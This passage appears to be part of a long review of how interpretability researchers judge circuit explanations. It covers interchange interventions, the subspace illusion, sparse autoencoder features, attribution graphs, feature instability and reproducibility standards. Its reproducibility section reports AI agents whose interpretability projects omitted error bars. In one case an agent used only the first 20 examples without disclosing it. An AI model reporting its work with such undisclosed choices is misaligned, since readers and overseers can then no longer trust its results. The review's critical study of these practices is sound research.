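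What counts as a good score is also unclear. A member of the team later said their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. They would be inclined to accept an explanation that recovered 95%, but couldn't say whether a lower score meant "mostly right" or "useless". They now prefer to judge an explanation by whether it helps with another task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. The low scores also helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research.

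### Swapping one variable

Causal scrubbing tests whether the network still performs well after replacements that shouldn't matter, while interchange interventions test whether a replacement that should matter changes the output in a specific way. Interchange interventions belong to a theory called causal abstraction. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the theory to 2019 work by Beckers and Halpern and to Geiger and colleagues, who applied it to neural networks. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

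Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with two-digit addition. To add 17 and 25, the algorithm adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes down 2 and carries 1. It then adds 1, 2 and the carried 1 to get 4, so the answer is 42. Suppose a researcher thinks one part of the network stores the carry.

1. Run the network on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and save the activation of that part.
2. Run the network on 17 + 25, but overwrite that part with the saved activation.
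3. Compare the result with the algorithm's answer when its carry is set to 0, which is 32.

An answer of 32 supports the hypothesis. If the network still answers 42, that part has no effect on the answer. If it answers 77, the part contains the whole answer to 30 + 47, not just the carry.

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. It depends on which pairs are chosen. If neither sum in a pair has a carry, the algorithm predicts no change, so a part that does nothing will count as a match. In half of the pairs that Mueller and colleagues use, the tens digits stay the same and the carry changes, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. The other half are random, and the carry changes in about half of those. A part with no effect would therefore score about 25%.

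The carry might correspond to a direction in activation space to which many neurons contribute, rather than to neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions. It rotates the activation vector into new coordinates, swaps a few of them between two inputs, and rotates the vector back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

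### The causal-variable track of MIB

MIB also ranks methods for finding variables like the carry. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. To separate these two variables, Mueller and colleagues use pairs of prompts whose options have different letters and a different order. Copying the position from the other prompt should make the model answer with the letter at that position in the original prompt. Copying the letter should make it answer with the other prompt's letter.

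The table shows IIA in Llama-3.1-8B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The third column is for a method that picks out individual dimensions of the vector without rotating it.

| Variable | DAS | Selected dimensions | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 46 (68) |
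| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 35 (45) |

DAS does best overall. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because DAS is the only method that builds its features using the algorithm's predictions. They consider the evidence strong for the multiple-choice algorithm but weak for the carry variable. The model may add without one, or it may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

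They also looked for two variables in the four S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit: the identity of the repeated name and its position. Here the algorithm predicts the logit difference, and the score is the mean squared error. For position, the error was 2.45 when they swapped the outputs of whole heads and 2.20 when they used DAS. For identity, it fell from 2.82 to 2.08. They conclude that the two signals can be partly separated by head and better separated by direction. But a mean squared error of 2.20 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 logits, so the algorithm predicts the effect of a swap only roughly.

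In a later competition based on MIB, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. Arad and colleagues report that this raised average IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70% in Llama-3.1-8B. On the carry, the team's submitted version scored 53%, no better than ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

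### The subspace illusion

Even an ordinary rotation can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping the activation along one direction can change the output as predicted, although the network doesn't normally use that direction to carry the variable. If $a$ is the activation on the current prompt, $a'$ the activation on the other prompt and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

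$$a + \big(v\cdot a' - v\cdot a\big)\,v.$$

Consider an activation with two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but no later component reads it. The second could change the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. Let $a = (-1, 0)$, $a' = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The projections on $v$ are $-1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1).$$

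The second coordinate has moved from 0 to 1, which changes the output. The direction $v$ seems to carry the variable because it combines a coordinate that varies but has no effect with one that has an effect but doesn't vary. Swapping the whole activation would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the output unchanged, which is a warning sign.

The hidden layers of MLP blocks provide many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity have no effect on its output. On IOI, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues' analysis found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream,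 and further experiments on the heads supported this second direction. They recommend gathering evidence beyond the final output before trusting a direction, and argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argue in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

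The example with two coordinates shows why this is hard to settle. The activation $(1, 0)$ is the sum of $(0.5, 0.5)$, which lies along $v$, and $(0.5, -0.5)$, which lies along a second direction. So one can say either that $v$ is inactive in normal use, or that it carries the variable but the second direction always cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a cancelling pair. Under either description, a researcher who only wants to control the output can use $v$, but one who wants to explain the intact model will find that the layer has no net effect.

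### Matching any algorithm to any network

The definition of causal abstraction allows maps from activations to variables that aren't rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

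An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Since every input produces a distinct activation, the map can identify both inputs in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that makes the later layers give that answer. The result then depends almost entirely on the map, and hardly at all on the network's own computation. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

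Their theorem shows only that such a map exists, so they tried to train one. They used Pythia models and a simple algorithm for IOI whose one variable records whether the two names come in the same order in both clauses. With a flexible nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% even in models with random weights, and it was also high in trained models too small to do the task. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn IOI at about step 3,000.

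The map did not always generalise. When the training and test prompts used different names, IIA on the test prompts was low. New prompts with familiar names had not revealed the problem, so this kind of check needs names that were absent from the training prompts.

### What justifies a linear map?

A rotation is too simple to act as a general lookup table. In experiments on Pythia-410M, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a linear map roughly followed the model's accuracy as the model learned the task, and approached 100% only at the end of training. This is expected if the test detects something the model has learned. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may also have learned part of the task.

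Sutter and colleagues say that results like these incline them to believe that the model encodes the variable linearly, but that they can't formally justify the inference. A linear map is appropriate if networks store information in linear directions, which the test assumes and so can't establish. The transformer's design provides some independent support, since attention heads and MLP blocks read the residual stream through matrices, which makes a linear direction easy for them to use. But other researchers have found information that networks appear to encode nonlinearly.

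Searching with a rotation gives little evidence of a carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which could mean that there is no carry or that its encoding is nonlinear. A sufficiently flexible map would probably find a carry in either case. Sutter and colleagues suggest using a linear map where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. Repeating the search on a network with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the map alone. Neither precaution removes the subspace illusion, which arises with linear maps.

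### Choosing between explanations that fit

More than one algorithm may still pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this problem in *Evaluating Explanations*, starting from the two incompatible accounts of networks trained on group multiplication. They use properties from the philosophy of science, called explanatory virtues, that they consider signs of a true explanation. Besides simplicity, these include the following.

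| Virtue | Meaning | Possible example for IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The explanation makes narrow predictions that could easily fail | It predicts the size of the logit difference, not just its sign |
| Unification | It connects observations that would otherwise seem separate | One mechanism explains both ABBA and BABA prompts |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that were not available when researchers proposed it | It predicts what happens when both names appear twice |
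| Being hard to vary | Nobody can improve it with a small change | Adding an exception for romantic objects doesn't pay for itself |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about neural networks | The same kinds of head do the same job in other models |

They define most of these mathematically. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit increases

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

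where $k$ measures its complexity. Suppose an exception for romantic objects improves the first term by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to describe. The total falls by 7, so the exception isn't worth adding. If it improved the fit by 20 bits, the original explanation would be the weaker one.

The formula is hard to apply to a real circuit because few circuit papers assign probabilities to data, and the length of a description depends on the language used. A poor explanation can also be hard to vary if every improvement requires a large change. The case for simplicity is even weaker for trained networks, since training doesn't guarantee that a network will use the simplest algorithm that works.

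Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. Fruitfulness is the easiest to test because it needs only a prediction and new data. The OpenAI researchers tested it by using their bracket-counting circuit to predict that long lists would cause mistakes, and Sutter and colleagues tested it by trying their maps on new names.

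## How is faithfulness judged when the parts are learned features?

So far the parts of a circuit have mostly been heads, MLP blocks or neurons. Many of these do several unrelated jobs, so a circuit can pass its tests and still be hard to read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-describes activations in terms that may be easier to interpret. It writes an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

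where each direction $v_i$ is a learned feature, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the features miss. There may be tens of thousands of features, but only a few are active at a time. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Building circuits from such features adds a second gap, because a circuit can be faithful to the re-description while the re-description is unfaithful to the model.

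### Keeping or dropping the errors

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4, of which the features contribute 3 and the errors 1. A circuit keeps features that contribute 2.7. If the contributions add and the empty circuit scores 0, the circuit can get three different scores.

| Treatment of the errors | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the circuit | (2.7 + 1)/4 | 92.5% |
| Drop them from the circuit only | 2.7/4 | 67.5% |
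| Drop them from both circuit and model | 2.7/3 | 90% |

The first score credits the circuit with a contribution that nobody can interpret, and the third measures only faithfulness to the re-description. The second score avoids both problems.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treated features and errors as separate nodes in their graph of Pythia-70M. They looked for circuits for four kinds of subject-verb agreement and measured faithfulness using mean ablation and the normalised formula MIB later used. They scored the circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier parts mostly handle particular words and the test prompts used different words from those used to find the circuits.

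Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair when the circuit includes errors, since one error node is a whole vector, so they also tested circuits without errors. The errors made up only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could score. Removing only the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

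They used the complement test to check completeness. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error left in place, so the errors can't do the task alone. The features also do badly without the errors.

The circuit that they interpreted in detail was much less faithful. They raised the threshold for inclusion to keep the number of nodes manageable, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21 for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"). Their account of how the model finds the subject's number and carries it past the clause is readable, but it describes a circuit that recovers only about a fifth of the performance.

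Some of the shortfall in such scores comes from choosing the wrong nodes. *RelP* (2025) used the same autoencoders but estimated each node's effect differently, and found more faithful circuits when the attention and MLP errors were left out.

An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, then ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

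### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed a method that explains one prompt at a time. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then replace the original model's MLP blocks with these features to get a replacement model. The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure.

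To study a particular prompt, they add the errors back and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original output. An ordinary faithfulness score would therefore be 100%, however little the features explained.

They draw an attribution graph from the local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge's weight is the amount one node directly adds to another. To score the graph, they take the absolute value of each weight and rescale the weights into each node to sum to 1. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the two scores as follows.

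- **Completeness score:** the share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than errors, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.
- **Replacement score:** the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without meeting an error.

This completeness score gives partial credit at each node, while the replacement score counts only paths that avoid errors at every step. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, the completeness score is 0.80, but a path of $\ell$ steps avoids errors only $0.8^\ell$ of the time. This completeness score is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' criterion and to the complement test.

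In the published example, on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length would give replacement scores of about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, so most of the difference in replacement scores could come from path length.

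Shorter paths are easier to read, but the model may use the longer ones. On a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, the ordinary transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapses into features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does use such a chain, the cross-layer version misrepresents it. Collapsing the chain would still raise the replacement score.

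Another problem with taking absolute values is that it ignores how positive and negative inputs cancel. Suppose features add 5 to a node and subtract 4.5, while an error adds 1. The features supply 9.5 of the 10.5 units of absolute input, so the node counts as 90% explained. But its net input is 1.5, and two-thirds of that comes from the error.

### What can raise the scores

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph that includes every MLP neuron has no errors and gets a replacement score of 1.0. Treating the whole network as a circuit creates the same problem, so researchers need to compare graphs with similar numbers of active features. When that number was fixed in the practical range of 10 to 100, one family of transcoders scored higher than a reduced set of neurons, but another did not.

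*Cross-Layer TopK* gives an example of an uneven comparison. Of its four designs, the one that reconstructed activations worst had the second-highest replacement score, which the paper attributes to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the top-scoring design. Scores also depend on the prompts. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rose as conversations got longer, for reasons the paper leaves open.

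The graphs that people read are also much smaller than those researchers usually score. Ameisen and colleagues prune the least influential nodes and count them as errors. This gave the following results for one prompt about an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

They then group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the interesting ones. They chose not to score these diagrams, which leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter score, from the website Neuronpedia, that gives credit only for features in the groups. This comes closer to scoring the explanation a reader sees.

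### Checking the graph against the model

Neither score shows whether the original model uses the same mechanism as its replacement. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the original model on 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, so the graph predicted fairly well which effects would be large.

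They also made the same changes in both models and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these changes and much worse at predicting their size. Lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

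Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Texas features and activating California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

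General damage would be unlikely to produce that particular answer, so the experiment is good evidence that these features can control which state the model uses. It is weaker evidence about how much they matter in normal operation. To change an answer, the team often had to push features to negative multiples of their usual activity or inject them at higher levels than usual. They also typically tried intervening at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. However, they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results.

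The procedure holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph, and checking them could not have shown the graph to be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

They informally estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one failed case, the prompt was a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused.

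Other graphs fail because they take attention patterns as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model can predict "Sally" by induction. The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to that word. Neither score reflects this omission. An attribution graph of the IOI task would have the same weakness, since much of Wang and colleagues' account explains how heads come to attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

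### Retraining the autoencoder

Anyone who repeats a feature-circuit analysis from scratch also has to train a new dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximise average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

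Two training runs shared only 42% of their 32,768 features, and about 35% of features appeared in just one of nine runs. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, two runs shared 30%. An older autoencoder design gave more stable features. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to the feature it was matched with in the other run was only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore miss interpretable features.

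These percentages count rare and common features equally. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them also harmed prediction much less, even when the researchers compensated by removing four times as many. A circuit built from influential features may therefore be more reproducible than the dictionary as a whole.

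Instability also doesn't always mean that a run has found something different. Suppose one run learns three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another learns

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

No feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 2/3 with any in the other, so none recurs by the usual cutoff. But both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where unstable features from different runs lay in much the same low-dimensional region. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of ambiguity underspecification, and distinguishes it from ambiguity caused by redundant routes in the model. For underspecification, it suggests restricting the permitted explanations, for example by favouring simpler ones.

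Feature stability depends heavily on the sparse autoencoder's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single training run predicted fairly well which features would be stable, so researchers could flag doubtful ones without retraining.

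Two features that point in similar directions may still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends ablating both features in each matched pair and reporting how many pairs have the same effect. In the image model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs had the same effect at layer 11 than at layer 6.

New examples can change a feature circuit even without retraining. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B to build vectors that reduce unwanted behaviour. Circuits built from two draws of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The resulting vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and changed the model's behaviour by similar amounts. *CircuitSteer* explains that each vector averages over many features, so it hardly depends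 on which edges the circuit includes. Stable control over behaviour is therefore weak evidence for any particular set of edges.

### Readable features in random networks

Readable features can also come from a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models, some with trained weights and some with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which highlighted words in a text had activated it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Both were well above the scores for a control in which each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

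In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models still mostly responded to only one or a few. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but attributes them partly to the automated scoring, citing other interpretability researchers. This is plausible, because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and traces of each word survive in a random network, as they did in the random BERT. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high scores are insufficient evidence of learned computation, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline.

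Their result casts more doubt on feature labels than on feature circuits. A random network can't do subject-verb agreement, so it has no such behaviour for a circuit to reproduce or an ablation to destroy. But causal tests can also be too easy to pass. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but restricted the autoencoder, for example by fixing its feature directions at random values or keeping them close to their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones, and 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90.

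The restricted autoencoders were only partly random. Even with fixed directions, training still determined when each feature was active. In the looser version, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point, since the required cosine similarity was only 0.8. The results therefore show that learning the directions freely barely improves scores on these benchmarks, but they don't show that the learned features are meaningless.

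Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features. A circuit built on such a dictionary would have to leave the contributions of many rare features in the errors or attribute them to the wrong features.

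### Where practice stands

Lindsey and colleagues treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test by intervening in the original model. They call interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions", and suggest that the specific limitations of their methods could guide future research. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his team's shift towards tasks that are relevant to safety problems and testable on today's models.

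## What should a paper report so that others can check it?

A circuit's score can change with the number of prompts used to compute a mean, the order in which a search tries the heads, or the edges that a test keeps. Other researchers need such details to check a result. Different ways of checking it reveal different errors.

| Check | Example for IOI | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
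| Rerun the original code on the original data | See whether the gap between circuit and model is 0.46 again | Missing files, broken code, misreported numbers | A mistake in the method, which the rerun will repeat |
| Repeat the study on new data | Generate new prompts and search for the circuit again | A result that depends on one sample | A bias that the method has on any sample |
| Reach the conclusion by another method | Swap the position signal in the S-inhibition heads and see whether the answer changes as predicted | A result that depends on one technique | An assumption that both methods share |

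A result can pass one check and fail another. For example, edge attribution patching (EAP) returns the same circuit when rerun on the same prompts but may return a different one on new prompts. Disagreement between methods is the hardest outcome to interpret because the methods may test slightly different claims, as mean ablation and resampling do.

### What happens when someone reruns the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which uses the coding agent Claude Code to rerun an interpretability project, repeat its experiments without seeing the final write-up, and grade it against a checklist. They tested it on 30 projects. Ten were the code repositories of human-written papers. AI agents produced the other 20, of which ten tried to replicate known results, such as the IOI circuit, and ten investigated open questions.

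More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but that figure overstates the problem. A project could fail because one block of code crashed, even if the next block fixed the error, or because it repeated code unnecessarily. MechEvalAgent also graded each project three times and failed it on an item if any of the three gradings failed it. On the item about repeated code, human evaluators agreed with the system for only 30–40% of projects.

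The most common consistency failure was reporting the main results without error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, which 80% of the projects did. These included all 20 of the AI agents' projects and four of the ten human-written ones. The overall rate is therefore mostly due to research by AI agents, although four in ten is still a lot for published work.

In one project, an agent looked for the circuit that completes acronyms and reported a logit correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, outside the checklist's 5% tolerance. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The undisclosed choice is more worrying than the size of the difference. If the correlation was taken across the 20 examples, a 95% interval around 0.66 would run from about 0.31 to 0.85, so a result of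 0.72 is unsurprising. A fixed tolerance of 5% is too strict for a sample this small and could be too loose for a very large one.

Some of the human-written repositories lacked code for experiments in their papers. One, on removing concepts from language models, had no scripts for its probing analysis or its tests against attacks. Another contained a notebook file that would not open. Someone who read only the papers would have missed both problems. When Bai and colleagues stopped the system from running code, its agreement with human evaluators fell from above 80% to about 45%.

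Only three of the researchers did the human grading for this comparison, with one person per project. They took 3.35 hours on average to grade a human-written repository, while MechEvalAgent took about one hour. The system caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 that they had missed. The checks for generality were lenient, since a finding passed if it held for at least one example in a new model.

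### Do the claims match the evidence?

Code can run correctly and still not support the paper's conclusion. Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims and ranked the method and wording of each on three levels. The lowest is association, such as being able to read a concept from the activations. The next is intervention, where changing a component changes the output. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt. A claim has a potential gap if its wording is at a higher level than its method.

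In the 16 papers on circuit discovery, an average of 64% of claims had a gap, the highest rate for any type of paper. Much of this is due to the coding rules, which count ablation and patching as interventions but count phrases like "the circuit" and "this head does X" as counterfactual claims. A circuit paper that uses the field's usual language will therefore show gaps almost automatically.

The annotations are also uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main set with human oversight. When seven models labelled the same claims from the same instructions, they found gaps in between 34% and 66% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% of claims in this test, compared with 53.5% in the main set. Agreement on the wording of claims was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing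 the rate of gaps as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One of their examples of strong wording comes from a paper whose findings several groups have replicated.

The audit's instructions to annotators classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the accompanying checklist for future papers classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probing paper that used the word would therefore have a gap of two rungs between its claim and its evidence under the instructions, but no gap under the checklist. The checklist is still useful because it makes authors write down what they measured, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, and which models and tasks the claim covers, so readers can judge the claim without agreeing on what "encodes" means.

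Lin and Liu looked for a different mismatch, in which a paper presents a good score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed for that support. They found this in 19 of 30 papers under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one. The coders read only abstracts, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had a section on assumptions. The evidence that such sections are missing therefore comes mostly from the smaller audit of ten papers, which one person coded.

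### What the proposed standards require

The most basic proposal, from Miller and colleagues, is that papers should describe the ablation in full. This takes almost no effort, and it helps even when nobody knows which choice of ablation is right.

Software can record many of these details automatically. CircuitKIT, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe, saves the model, task, discovery method, settings and resulting scores in one file. Anyone with the file can test the same circuit with another ablation or compare it with circuits from other methods. The toolkit runs six kinds of test:

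- patching everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations
- ablating everything outside the circuit
- repeating discovery on new samples
- changing the way prompts are corrupted
- comparing the circuit with random ones of equal size
- trying the circuit on a related task

It also gives no normalised score when the clean and corrupted results are nearly equal, which prevents some extreme outliers. But none of the six tests involves removing subsets of the circuit, which Wang and colleagues' completeness and minimality criteria require, so a paper could report all six results without showing whether the circuit leaves out backup components or includes idle ones.

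Méloux and colleagues suggest drawing at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, finding a circuit from each, and calling the result stable if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8. Papers could still report circuits that fall short, but with a warning. The IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small had an index of 0.67, so they would need the warning.

Méloux and colleagues call the 0.8 threshold tentative, and no theory supports it over 0.7 or 0.9. It is also harder for small circuits to meet. Swapping one edge in a seven-edge circuit is enough to fail, while two random circuits that each contain 89% of the model's edges would pass. If 0.8 became a condition of publication, researchers could meet it by reporting larger circuits. Papers should therefore report the index with the circuit's size, its faithfulness and the index for random circuits. Méloux and colleagues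 also note that an index weighted by importance might reveal a stable core that the ordinary index does not show.

The compute needed for resampling depends on the discovery method. Repeating EAP 100 times is often practical, but Makou and colleagues' ACDC circuits took nearly ten hours of GPU time each, so 100 resamples would take almost 1,000 hours. A researcher without that much GPU time could run ten resamples and report the range, which is less precise but much better than one run.

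Méloux and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis with other settings and intervention strengths. They corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors in GPT-2 small, and the circuits changed as the noise grew. Circuit overlap varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. If a paper used only that level, readers couldn't tell from it that slightly more or less noise could produce a different circuit.

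### Stating assumptions and plans

Lin and Liu want papers to disclose the assumptions behind any causal claim. Their protocol has five steps.

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what evidence would count against it.
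5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusion if the assumptions were wrong.

One assumption behind activation patching is that the effect doesn't travel through a normally dormant route. A large effect can't confirm this, because it would look the same if it did take such a route. The researcher needs a separate experiment, such as checking whether the route is active in the unpatched model.

Lin and Liu consider three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need causal theory, and they reply that papers can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. The second is that formal disclosure is premature in a young field, and they reply that the protocol doesn't impose any particular theory. The third objection, that authors will fill the new section with boilerplate, is the most serious. They suggest that reviewers check whether authors say what could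 prove an assumption wrong, but a reviewer with little time may just check that the section exists.

A researcher who tries twenty combinations of metric and ablation can describe the best one in full detail without mentioning the other nineteen. Readers can't detect this from a description written afterwards, but they can if the researcher pre-registered the choices before seeing the results, as Mahale did. Bai and colleagues similarly compare an agent's original plan with its code. For human-written projects, however, they had to extract the plan from the finished paper, so this check couldn't reveal whether the authors had changed the plan during the project.

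Most tests of a circuit come after its discovery, so a researcher could explore freely on one set of prompts, then register the circuit, metric and ablation before running the tests on another. Nobody can register a circuit before finding it, and strict rules during exploration would discourage people from following up surprises. Joshi and colleagues likewise say their checklist shouldn't discourage exploratory work, and that a narrow claim with clear limits contributes more than a broad one without enough evidence.

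### Checking after publication

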